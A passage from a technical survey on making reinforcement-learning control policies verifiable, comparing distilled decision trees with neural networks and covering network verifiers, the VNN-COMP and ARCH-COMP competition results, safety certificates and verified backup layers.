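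To combine scores across tasks, Kohler and colleagues rescaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. On classic control, the students almost always matched their teachers. On the robots and the Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method. Students that learned only from states the teacher had visited did worse than students trained with DAGGER.

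Among the policy families, small networks did best overall on classic control and trees did best on Atari. Kohler and colleagues then picked the best policy of each family for each task and ran it for 100 new episodes. They translated every policy into plain Python without loops or array operations, and measured its simplicity by its size in bytes and the time it needs to compute an action. A network gave the best combination of return and simplicity on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. Only students above a certain level of simplicity solved Pong, possibly because a small student is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data.

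None of the students solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables and 18 actions. Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict how simple the good policies for a task would be. The number of state variables was the most useful feature for predicting both running time, with 81% of the total importance, and size, with 36%. This is suggestive at best, because there were only 16 tasks and the games with the most variables differ from the others in many other ways.

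The meaning of "solved" varies in this literature. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at a return of 3,000 and Pong at 14 points out of 21. They lowered some of the usual thresholds because even the teachers didn't reach them. On Hopper, for example, one available teacher earned 2,200, below the standard threshold of 3,800. A student can therefore solve a task and still perform far worse than the best networks.

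### How small the tested networks are

The networks in this comparison are much smaller than those people normally train. For LunarLander, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons has 484 parameters. *PoPS* (2020), which studies how to shrink networks, starts from a LunarLander network with three layers of 64 neurons and about 9,000 parameters. The largest student in this comparison has about 5% as many and still performed well.

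On Seaquest, the first layer of a small student network has to compress 180 variables into at most 16 numbers. These networks failed there along with the trees, so the result isn't evidence that trees in particular are too weak. The students may have been too small, or 100,000 training samples may have been too few.

The choice of inputs may also have mattered. INTERPRETER, an earlier method by Kohler and colleagues, used only the 54 Seaquest variables that ever change, and its 64-node programs matched or nearly matched their teacher's performance on that game. This is consistent with the failure in the later study, which required a fixed score of 2,000 points, whereas INTERPRETER's programs were compared only with their teacher.

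### HalfCheetah and the choice of teacher

For years, the best-known result for decision trees on a robot was the HalfCheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues trained in 2018. It had 9,757 nodes, 4,879 of them leaves, and kept 96% of its teacher's return (4,014 against 4,189). Checking a single decision still takes little compute, about 83,000 interval comparisons, but nobody could read a tree this large, and a proof over many steps would have to split its sets of states along thousands of leaf boundaries.

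The 96% also depends on a teacher that is weak by later standards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) used a teacher that earned 8,898. The paper's tree had at most 1,024 leaves, about a fifth as many as the 2018 tree. It earned 5,023, which is more than the 2018 tree earned but only 56% of its own teacher's return. The two studies probably used different versions of the simulator, so the returns are only roughly comparable, but they show that the percentage depends as much on the teacher as on the tree.

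Ringer and Tokic distilled trees for ten tasks with INTERPRETER's method and the same limit of 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −86 | −84 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −174 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 236 | 262 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
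| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The results follow the same pattern as those of Kohler and colleagues, with little or no loss on classic control and large losses on two of the three robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. These two have 17 state variables each, whereas Swimmer has eight and cannot fall over. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves causes the large losses.

Which of these tasks the trees solve depends on whose thresholds are used. The Walker2d tree passes Ringer and Tokic's threshold of 1,500 but not Kohler and colleagues' 2,000. The Pendulum tree just misses Ringer and Tokic's −200 and easily passes Kohler and colleagues' −400.

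### Return against tree size

Ringer and Tokic then cut the trees down and measured the return after each cut. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones and runs the smaller tree. If the return drops by more than a set amount in one step, or falls below a floor set for the whole process, the program undoes the cut and tries again, removing half as many nodes.

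On most tasks, the return declined slowly at first and then collapsed below a certain size. CartPole could go from eight leaves to six without a loss. On Acrobot, a few cuts even raised the return. These are some of the steps for the continuous version of LunarLander:

| Leaves | 1,024 | 769 | 654 | 126 | 116 | 32 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 237 | 231 | 219 | 164 | 138 | 206 | 185 |

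The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116. The dip between these sizes must come from the order in which the program removed nodes, or from noise, because a policy class with a larger leaf limit still includes the smaller tree. Single-episode returns vary by around 100 points or more, and the 32-leaf tree is the best of the five trees with 29 to 33 leaves, which average 187. These results suggest that a tree with about 30 leaves can keep some 70% of the teacher's return on this task.

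This kind of pruning can make a policy unsafe. A branch that the policy almost never visits barely affects the average return, but it may handle a rare emergency. The CartPole tree discussed earlier had a nearly perfect return but failed from 12 of 100 million start states. No test of average return would detect the removal of the few nodes that handle such states, so an engineer would have to repeat the proof after pruning.

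### LunarLander across studies

Published results seem to conflict most on LunarLander. Large distilled trees match or beat their teachers, while several small trees trained directly by reinforcement learning crash. Size is the obvious explanation, and *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) provides the best test of it, because it compares four kinds of tree with the same limit of 32 leaves.

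Their own method, DTSemNet, trains a hard oblique tree by rewriting it as a ReLU network that always makes the same choice. One way to build such a network is to give every leaf a score. Let z be the weighted sum at a test, with the tree going right if z > 0 and left otherwise. Each test adds to a leaf's score:

- max(0, z) if the leaf lies to the right of the test
- max(0, −z) if it lies to the left
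- max(0, z) + max(0, −z), which equals |z|, if the test is not on the leaf's path

The leaf that the state reaches gets |z| from every test. The path to any other leaf differs from the state's path at some test, where that leaf gets 0, so its score is lower. Picking the leaf with the highest score therefore gives the same result as following the tree, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust the weights. The method doesn't need the soft decisions or straight-through estimates of earlier methods.

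The table compares their results with others. The leaf counts for Marton and colleagues are averages over five tasks.

| Policy | Study | Tests | Leaves | Training | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | Marton and colleagues | one variable | about 26 | direct | −57 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | Marton and colleagues | one variable | about 146 | imitation | −150 |
| ICCT | Panda and colleagues | one variable | 32 | direct | −85 |
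| VIPER | Panda and colleagues | one variable | 32 | imitation | 87 |
| Distilled tree | Ringer and Tokic | as in INTERPRETER | up to 1,024 | imitation | 233 |
| DGT | Panda and colleagues | slanted | 32 | direct | 184 |
| DTSemNet | Panda and colleagues | slanted | 32 | direct | 253 |
| Best hard mixture | Vasic and colleagues | slanted | 7 | imitation | 248 |

Tree size affects performance when each test uses a single variable. In Panda and colleagues' experiments, VIPER scored 87 with 32 leaves and needed more than 1,300 leaves to match DTSemNet. But size doesn't explain all the differences in scores, because the four trees with 32 leaves scored between −85 and 253.

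Some of that range comes from the slanted tests. A slanted test on eight variables has nine adjustable numbers, so the 31 tests in a 32-leaf tree have 279. An axis-aligned tree with 1,300 leaves has 1,299 tests, each with a variable and a threshold, or about 2,600 numbers. The slanted tree therefore has both fewer leaves and fewer numbers.

Training method accounts for much of the rest. ICCT and VIPER both use single-variable tests and had the same number of leaves, but differ by 172 points. DGT and DTSemNet both use slanted tests and differ by 69 points. Neither imitating a teacher nor learning directly is consistently better. Direct training did better in Marton and colleagues' experiments, but VIPER, which imitates a teacher, beat ICCT, which learns directly, in Panda and colleagues' experiments.

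Comparisons between the studies are less reliable. The distilled trees of Marton and colleagues had more than four times as many leaves as Panda and colleagues' VIPER trees but scored 237 points lower, so the studies must differ in something other than tree size. Their teachers differed, with returns from 149 for Ringer and Tokic to 241 for Marton and colleagues. Some studies limited tree depth and others limited the number of leaves. Panda and colleagues tested five policies for 100 episodes each, Marton and colleagues tested five for five episodes each, and Vasic and colleagues reported the best result of a large search.

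Ringer and Tokic's tree beat its teacher by 84 points. They suggest that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. Like VIPER, INTERPRETER keeps the best of several trees.

An earlier result suggests that pure imitation is part of the problem. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) describes a tree of depth 3 with nonlinear tests. When trained only to copy a teacher's actions, the tree brought the craft close to the pad and then hovered above it. It landed after the same rules were further optimised in the simulator. The tree was therefore already large enough to land the craft, although its nonlinear tests would be hard for a solver to handle.

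On LunarLander, a policy can be easy to check one decision at a time without losing any return. The DTSemNet trees scored 253, while networks with about the same number of parameters scored 245 in the same experiment. Verifying one decision of such a tree requires solving at most 32 linear programs.

The gap also closes when the actions are continuous and every leaf contains a linear formula. On continuous LunarLander, ICCT reached a return of 256 with at most 16 leaves and single-variable tests, while Ringer and Tokic's tree with fixed actions needed 1,024 leaves to reach 236. DTSemNet reached 282 and the network 276. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with 24 state variables, DTSemNet reached 325 and the network 315. But the networks were limited to the size of the trees, so these results do not show that trees match larger networks.

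### The argument that no trade-off need exist

Some researchers reject the idea that simple models must perform worse. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. The argument needs three premises:

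1. High-stakes decisions call for a model that people can understand.
2. For each such task, some interpretable model performs as well as the best opaque one.
3. People can find that model with reasonable effort.

The argument for understanding a model is that mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot in an opaque one. For control, one could reply that a proof can give an assurance of safety that reading the model cannot. The six CartPole trees that nobody could prove safe were only seven levels deep, yet reading them did not settle whether they were safe. An engineer who has a proof that a network never leaves its safe region may not need to read it.

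Whether a good interpretable model exists depends on the task. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that one exists for a family of mazes. In these mazes, an agent moves through a d-dimensional space with k box-shaped obstacles, one unit at a time along one axis, and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. For every such maze, a decision tree with linear tests represents an optimal policy, and for a fixed number of dimensions its depth grows only like log k.

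The proof works as follows in two dimensions:

1. Extend every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines form a grid, and each cell is either entirely inside an obstacle or entirely free.
2. From any free cell, some shortest path to the goal first goes to a corner of that cell and then moves from corner to corner. A standard shortest-path algorithm can therefore compute the distance V(c) from every corner c to the goal.
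3. The tree finds the agent's cell by binary search, first among the vertical lines and then among the horizontal ones.
4. It then compares the cell's corners and picks the one with the smallest value of d(s, c) + V(c), where d(s, c) is the number of steps from the agent's position s to the corner. Within one cell, this is a linear function of the position, so each comparison is a linear test.

With ten obstacles, there are up to 21 lines in each direction. Binary search takes five tests per direction and choosing among four corners takes three more, so the depth is 13. The tree can have more than 5,000 leaves, because the number of cells grows like k² in two dimensions and k^d in general. Depth measures the work of following one decision, which is what matters to a person with a single question. A verifier may have to go through all the leaves, so the theorem is more relevant to interpretability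 than to verifiability.

Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call the policy interpretable because it is a tree, without measuring whether anyone can understand it. The theorem also requires a complete map of the maze and predictable moves. The one kind of noise it allows is that every move may fail with the same probability and leave the agent where it was, which does not change the best route.

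Mansour and colleagues do not claim that the result extends to every task. They name Go, chess and Atari as areas where good opaque policies exist but nobody has found an interpretable equivalent, and they leave open whether one exists. A strict size limit can rule out an equivalent. On the small FrozenLake grid, for example, a solver proved that no tree of depth 2 comes close to the best policy, though slightly larger trees do.

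*The Secrets of Machine Learning* says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, the lack of good ones is weak evidence that none exist. LunarLander supports this, since many small trees crashed before better training produced one that lands. People have tried to build interpretable models for robots and Atari games, however. Kohler and colleagues trained 5,400 student policies for those tasks to imitate their teachers, and on average the students performed worse. But their search covered only a small part of what is possible, because all the students learned by imitation and none of the trees had more than a few hundred leaves.

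### Symbolic states and pixels

Nearly all of these results assume a symbolic state. A simulator supplies this state directly, but a robot with a camera has to compute it from images. For Atari, the trees of Kohler and colleagues use *OCAtari* (2023), which runs the games and lists the on-screen objects and their properties. It reads this list from the console's memory, not the image, so the scores include no perception errors.

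If a network E extracts the state from an image and a tree T picks the action, the whole policy is

action = T(E(image))

A proof about the tree T covers every state that T might receive, but it does not show that E reports the correct state. Suppose T provably moves the paddle up whenever the reported position of the ball is above the paddle. If E reports the position of part of the background as the ball's, the agent misses the ball even though T does what the proof guarantees.

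A robustness proof can partly bridge this gap. If the tree's action stays the same when every variable shifts by up to ε, then any extraction error smaller than ε is harmless in that state. Bastani and colleagues computed this distance for five states of Atari Pong and found values between 0.5 and 2.8. However, their state also included the velocity, acceleration and jerk of the paddle, where jerk is the rate at which the acceleration changes. If a program computes these from differences between frames, small errors grow. Write p₀ to p₃ for the paddle's position in four successive frames:

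```
velocity      = p₁ − p₀                  error up to 2δ
acceleration  = p₂ − 2p₁ + p₀            error up to 4δ
jerk          = p₃ − 3p₂ + 3p₁ − p₀      error up to 8δ
```

Here δ is the largest error in a single position. To keep every variable within 0.5 of its true value, the detector would have to locate the paddle to within 1/16 of a unit. Even that accuracy would not help if the detector missed the ball, or if the true state lay next to one of the tree's thresholds, where ε is close to zero.

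Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to rely on symbolic states in safety-critical systems, partly because most proofs need a model of the environment expressed in such states anyway. This argument is convincing when sensors measure the quantities directly, as with a joint angle or a motor's speed. It is less convincing for a car that has to recognise pedestrians, because the proof does not cover recognition, which is the hardest part of the task.

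Panda and colleagues note that trees need so many leaves for images that they lose their advantages. Two recent studies instead used a network to compress the image and a tree to work with the result. The first, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), reduced four successive Atari frames to 16 numbers and fitted trees and regression models to the actions of trained teacher networks. On Ms. Pac-Man, a tree slightly outperformed one of its three teachers, and on RoadRunner trees slightly outperformed two.

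But the 16 numbers have no meaning a person could name. One tree begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. An engineer can't turn "never walk into a ghost" into a condition on such features, so the tree has no obvious safety property to prove. Qian and Zhao list this loss of meaning as a limitation.

They also found that fidelity predicts return poorly on these games. A logistic regression chose the same action as its teacher in 82.9% of states on Ms. Pac-Man but scored badly, while a tree that agreed with its teacher only 54.7% of the time on RoadRunner outscored it.

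The second study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), fitted the models to every state the teacher visited in 1,000 episodes instead of a selected few. Trees again generally did better than the regression models. Good results relative to a teacher can mean little, though. One of the Ms. Pac-Man teachers took the same action throughout the recorded episodes, so a tree with a single leaf could copy it perfectly.

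Agents that use named objects or concepts avoid the problem of meaningless features. According to Kohler and colleagues, wrong goals are easier to notice and correct in these agents, but earlier versions needed building blocks carefully designed by hand. INTERPRETER's trees did not need these, and they performed about as well as their teachers on most of the games when given object lists read from the game's memory.

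None of these studies measured how much return a tree loses as object extraction gets worse. The experiment would be simple, since *OCAtari* also provides a dataset of game images with the correct list of objects for each. One could train a detector on it, run the same tree with the true states and with the detected ones, and compare the returns. Until someone does this, the measured loss in return for verifiable policies on Atari excludes any loss from detection errors.

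## Verifying neural policies directly

All the restrictions on policies discussed so far rest on the assumption that ordinary networks are too hard to verify. That was plausible in 2018, when the verifier Reluplex took minutes to answer a question about Pong for a network, and the same question took under three seconds for a decision tree. Network verifiers have improved greatly since then, but more at verifying single decisions than whole runs.

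### Bounds instead of case splits

Reluplex worked through the on-off cases of individual units. Most leading verifiers now compute bounds on the output over a whole box of inputs and split the box only where the bounds are too loose. The most successful is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and how to apply it to control.

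A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units is enough to show the idea:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, x − 0.5)
F  = h1 − h2 + 0.2
```

Let F be the score for pushing right minus the score for pushing left. The claim "the policy always pushes right" means that F > 0 for every x, which is true because F never falls below 0.2.

The simplest method gives each unit its own interval. Here h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 0.5, so F is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. This bound doesn't prove the claim. It combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, although no single x produces both.

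Linear bounds avoid much of this error because they keep track of x. If a unit's weighted sum z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, then

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. For h2, z runs from −1.5 to 0.5, which gives h2 ≤ 0.25x + 0.25. For h1, the lower bound is αx. Together they give

F ≥ αx − (0.25x + 0.25) + 0.2 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.05

The lowest value of this line is −0.8 with α = 1, −0.3 with α = 0, and −0.05 with α = 0.25. Even the best α narrowly fails here. The program optimises α by gradient methods, and the α in its name refers to this choice.

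The next step is to split the interval at x = 0. On the left half both units are off, so F equals 0.2. On the right half h1 equals x and the upper bound on h2 tightens to 0.5x, so F is at least 0.5x + 0.2. F is therefore positive on both halves, which completes the proof.

This procedure, branch and bound, keeps halving every box that it cannot settle. One rule is to cut along the variable whose slope in the linear bound, multiplied by the width of the box, is largest. The program can also split on whether a unit is on or off, and the β in its name stands for the extra variables that add this information to the bounds. To bound a deep network, the program starts at the output and replaces one layer after another with linear bounds until only the inputs are left. That takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but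 the number of boxes still grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Single decisions: the 2026 competition

An annual competition tests what such methods can verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track and six in a second track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists seven tools and 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both competitions.

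The 2026 main track had 3,373 queries, nearly all about single inputs to a network. Typical properties were that small changes to an image never change its class, or that an output stays within limits. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%. A deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting settled 46%.

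These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

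Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks. The proofs about an intruder directly ahead took Reluplex 11 minutes per network on average, and α,β-CROWN now takes about two seconds or less. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor. Some of the 186 queries originally took days or never finished, but three tools have since settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per query.

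Network size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its queries changed only one pixel. The vision transformers were far smaller but much harder to verify, because they multiply intermediate values together and each product needs its own approximation. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1. The tools settled 36 queries on these networks, all by finding counterexamples.

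The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could go unnoticed there. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, which is a reason to treat its perfect score with caution.

The tools' correctness is a concern. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which received one. Rounding adds to the problem because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use to run networks. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that others can check. Verifying a tree takes only a loop over its leaves, and an engineer can inspect that program in an afternoon.

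One benchmark uses the kind of construction behind the NP-completeness proof to encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles. This is consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns only the worst case.

For neural policies with a handful of state variables and a few hundred units, checking one decision now usually takes seconds. A decision tree still guarantees a limit on how much computation the check needs, but the practical gap that Bastani and colleagues measured in 2018 has mostly disappeared.

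### Whole runs: the ARCH competition

A second competition covers closed loops, in which a network controls a physical system over many steps. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) to 12 benchmarks. All four use reachability analysis, as the verifiers for trees do, but they have to bound the network's output over each set of states instead of looking up the action in a leaf.

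One collision-avoidance benchmark uses nine small networks that tell a pilot once per second whether to climb or descend. An intruder flies 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending, and the gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, verification tools proved the system safe. At 22.5, it is safe if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but unsafe if the pilot picks the worst one. At 25.5, the tools found a violation.

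No advice from the networks could have prevented that last failure. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is about 10.7 feet per second squared. Even at this rate, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. Checking one network on one input could not reveal any of this.

The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The systems have between two and 12 state variables.

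| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 neurons | 50 | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Satellite-style attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it, in 3 to 7 s |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it, in 412 and 135 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
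| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof for the full start set |
| CartPole | 4 | at most 5 layers | 500 | CORA proved it for a smaller start set, in 227 s |

On 10 of the 12 benchmarks, at least one tool reached a verdict for the full set of starting states. For collision avoidance, the verdict holds only under fixed assumptions about the pilot. No tool reached a verdict for the full set on docking or CartPole. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to docking's nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target, and to CartPole's many control steps. The results hardly changed from 2025, apart from some faster times.

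The start sets are often tiny. In the attitude-control task, each of the six variables varies by only 0.01. Covering ranges ten times as wide in every variable would take a million boxes of the original size, or about 60 days on one machine at CORA's five seconds per box.

A verification result can also depend on how the tool models time. immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption, a single-pendulum controller violates its specification, while the other three tools proved that it meets the specification when it reacts at fixed intervals.

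### Trees and networks on the same task

Both kinds of policy have been the subject of CartPole proofs, although the set-ups differ in nearly every respect:

| | Network, with CORA | Trees of König and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start set: position, velocity, angle, angular velocity | ±0.04, ±0.02, ±0.04, ±0.02 | ±0.05 for each |
| Action | adjustable acceleration | full push left or right |
| Period | 10 s, 500 decisions | 4 s, 200 decisions |
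| Property | position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 during the last 2 s | pole within 12 degrees and cart on the track throughout |
| Outcome | proof | no proof for any tree |

The network's set of starting states has about a tenth of the volume of the standard set, but the proof covers a full ten seconds and shows that the system settles almost exactly in the centre, which is a much stricter requirement than keeping the pole up. In this case, trees were not easier to verify than the network.

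The reason is probably the kind of action rather than the network itself. The network can push gently near the centre, and a tree with linear formulas in its leaves could do the same. Constant full pushes keep forcing the verifier to split its sets. Schilling and colleagues' unlimited proof for a plain CartPole tree covers only the pole, not the cart.

The docking benchmark gives the opposite result. The network remains unverified on the full start set, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of both velocities, which leaves a quarter of the set's volume. Kresse and colleagues' proofs for logic circuits cover a larger start set than the benchmark's. Their verifier relies on the circuits' fixed action in each cell, so the result depends on how well the verifier suits the policy as well as on the policy class.

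Verification has handled more state variables for networks than for trees. CORA's quadrotor has 12, although six of them start at exactly zero, whereas the quadrotor that Schilling and colleagues verified with a tree has six. The tasks also differed, since the network held a given altitude and the tree flew through a corridor. Neither kind of controller has been verified on the walking robots where networks most clearly outperform small trees.

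### Certificates

Following sets for hundreds of steps is not the only way to prove something about a closed loop. A certificate is a function that turns a claim about unlimited time into a condition on a single step. One kind is the Lyapunov function V, the artificial energy in Bastani and colleagues' stability proof. Li and colleagues write the condition for a network as follows, where g(x) is the state after x:

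```
for every state x in the box:
    V(x) ≥ ρ
    or  ( V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)  and  g(x) is in the box )
```

If this holds, and V is zero only at the resting state and positive elsewhere, every run that starts inside the box with V below ρ stays there and converges to the resting state. With κ = 0.1, V after 50 steps is at most about 0.5% of its starting value. The policy, the equations of motion and V can all go into one large formula, so a verifier for single inputs can check the condition directly.

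Two other certificates work similarly. A barrier function is positive inside a safe region and limits how fast a run may approach the edge, so no run can leave the region. A contraction metric is a measure of distance under which any two runs move closer together.

Two of the VNN-COMP benchmarks consist of certificates. One concerns the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor that moves in a plane, with six state variables. Its 80 queries each cover a ring of states between two energy levels. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any. The benchmark replaces the true motion with a small network that approximates it, so the proofs apply to the approximation. The α,β-CROWN team reports in Kaulen and colleagues that a technique new in 2025 more than halved the running time for such problems.

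The difficulty with certificates is finding them. If V is wrong, the verifier reports a failure even when the policy is perfectly stable.

### Training a network for its verifier

Because of this, many researchers train the policy and its certificate together. One approach is to search for states that violate the condition, add them to the training data and repeat. Li and colleagues point out that this usually needs carefully chosen starting weights, and that the final network may still be hard to verify.

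Certified training uses the verifier's own bounds. The lower bounds that α,β-CROWN computes change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can push them up. The program divides the state space into boxes, and any box with a negative bound adds to the training loss:

loss = average over all boxes of max(0, −lower bound)

When a box is hard to train on, the method splits it further. On the planar quadrotor, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

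Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, applied the idea to a quadrotor with ten state variables. They took under ten minutes, excluding compilation, to train a policy and a contraction metric and to verify that the condition holds throughout a ten-dimensional region.

Contraction requires that a certain 10 × 10 matrix, once made symmetric, has no positive eigenvalue. Bound propagation gives an interval for each of the 100 entries. Trying every combination of upper and lower limits would require checking 2^100 matrices, more than 10^30. A known theorem reduces this to 2^10 = 1,024 matrices, which a graphics processor can check in parallel, but the number still doubles with every additional state variable.

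How one writes the condition also matters. With a single state variable, these two expressions are equal, and contraction requires them to be at most zero:

```
S  = 2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ' + 2cΘ²
2G = 2Θ·(Θ' + Θ·(J + c))
```

Θ sets the scale of the distance, Θ' is its rate of change, J describes how fast the dynamics push neighbouring states apart, and c is the required rate of contraction. For Θ between 0.5 and 1, Θ' between −2 and −1.5, J between −1 and 1, and c = 0.5, interval arithmetic puts S between −5.75 and 1.5, but 2G between −5 and 0. Only the second form gives a proof, because the first repeats variables more often and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as independent.

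Two runs are guaranteed to approach each other as long as they and the shortest path between them stay inside the verified region. The guarantee does not by itself ensure that they stay there, which matters for safety.

### What verifiability costs inside the neural class

The navigation benchmark in the ARCH competition was designed to measure how training affects verification. It includes two controllers with the same architecture, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the standard controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the start set into 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the set-trained controller.

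Changing the training but not the policy class made verification up to 180 times faster. Sasaki and colleagues compare verification times but not returns, so it is unclear whether the easier-to-verify controller also performs worse.

Figures for image classifiers cover both sides of the trade-off between expressiveness and verifiability. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks trained to be provably robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no allowed change to the pixels alters the result. ε is the largest allowed change to each pixel value.

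| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for the larger ε gives a stronger guarantee but lowers ordinary accuracy by 26 points, even though the networks can still represent every function their architecture allows. This figure compares two kinds of certified training, so measuring the full loss of accuracy would require a comparison with a network trained only for accuracy.

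The first two rows show the trade-off between expressiveness and verifiability almost directly. The wider network is more accurate, but its certified accuracy is 5.7 points lower and the verifier runs out of time more than twice as often. The wider network is not necessarily less robust, because if all the timed-out properties were true, it would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%.

These results are for images, which have thousands of inputs, and may not carry over to controllers with six inputs. Controllers also benefit from smoothness regardless of verification, because jerky actions often make a system harder to stabilise. Testing whether the results carry over would require reporting both return and verification time for the same controllers.

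### Repairing a network

Kresse and colleagues' box-by-box repair doesn't work for an ordinary network because each weight affects the output over much of the state space. Retraining on counterexamples can remove one fault and introduce another, so verification has to start again after each round. König and colleagues' method for trees has the same weakness because it retrains the whole tree.

The second certificate benchmark in VNN-COMP gives some idea of what repair can achieve. Its designers provide two safety certificates for each control task, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning, and their published software includes training guided by a verifier. In 2026 the benchmark had 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for systems with two to six state variables. The three best tools proved six certificates correct and refuted the other six. We would expect this split if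 fine-tuning had repaired every certificate, but the totals don't show which six passed. Repair can also change the certificate without changing the policy, so a successful repair may fix the safety argument without making the controller safer.

### A verified layer around an unverified network

It is also possible to leave the network alone and prove only that a simple backup controller is safe. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) did this in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They approximate a trained network with a short program and find an invariant set, a set of safe states that the program never leaves. While the system runs, a safety layer checks each action:

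```
could the network's action lead out of the invariant set ?
 ├─ no:  use the network's action
 └─ yes: use the backup program's action
```

If the run starts in the invariant set and the model of the environment is right, the system stays safe whatever the network does. The network doesn't have to be verified, so it can have millions of parameters. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) alternates between updating the network and updating the backup controller, which keeps the agent safe during training as well.

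Li and colleagues describe a related certificate, the control barrier function, which proves that every state in the safe region has at least one available action that keeps the system safe. A layer can then check the policy's action and, if it violates the barrier condition, replace it with one that satisfies the condition.

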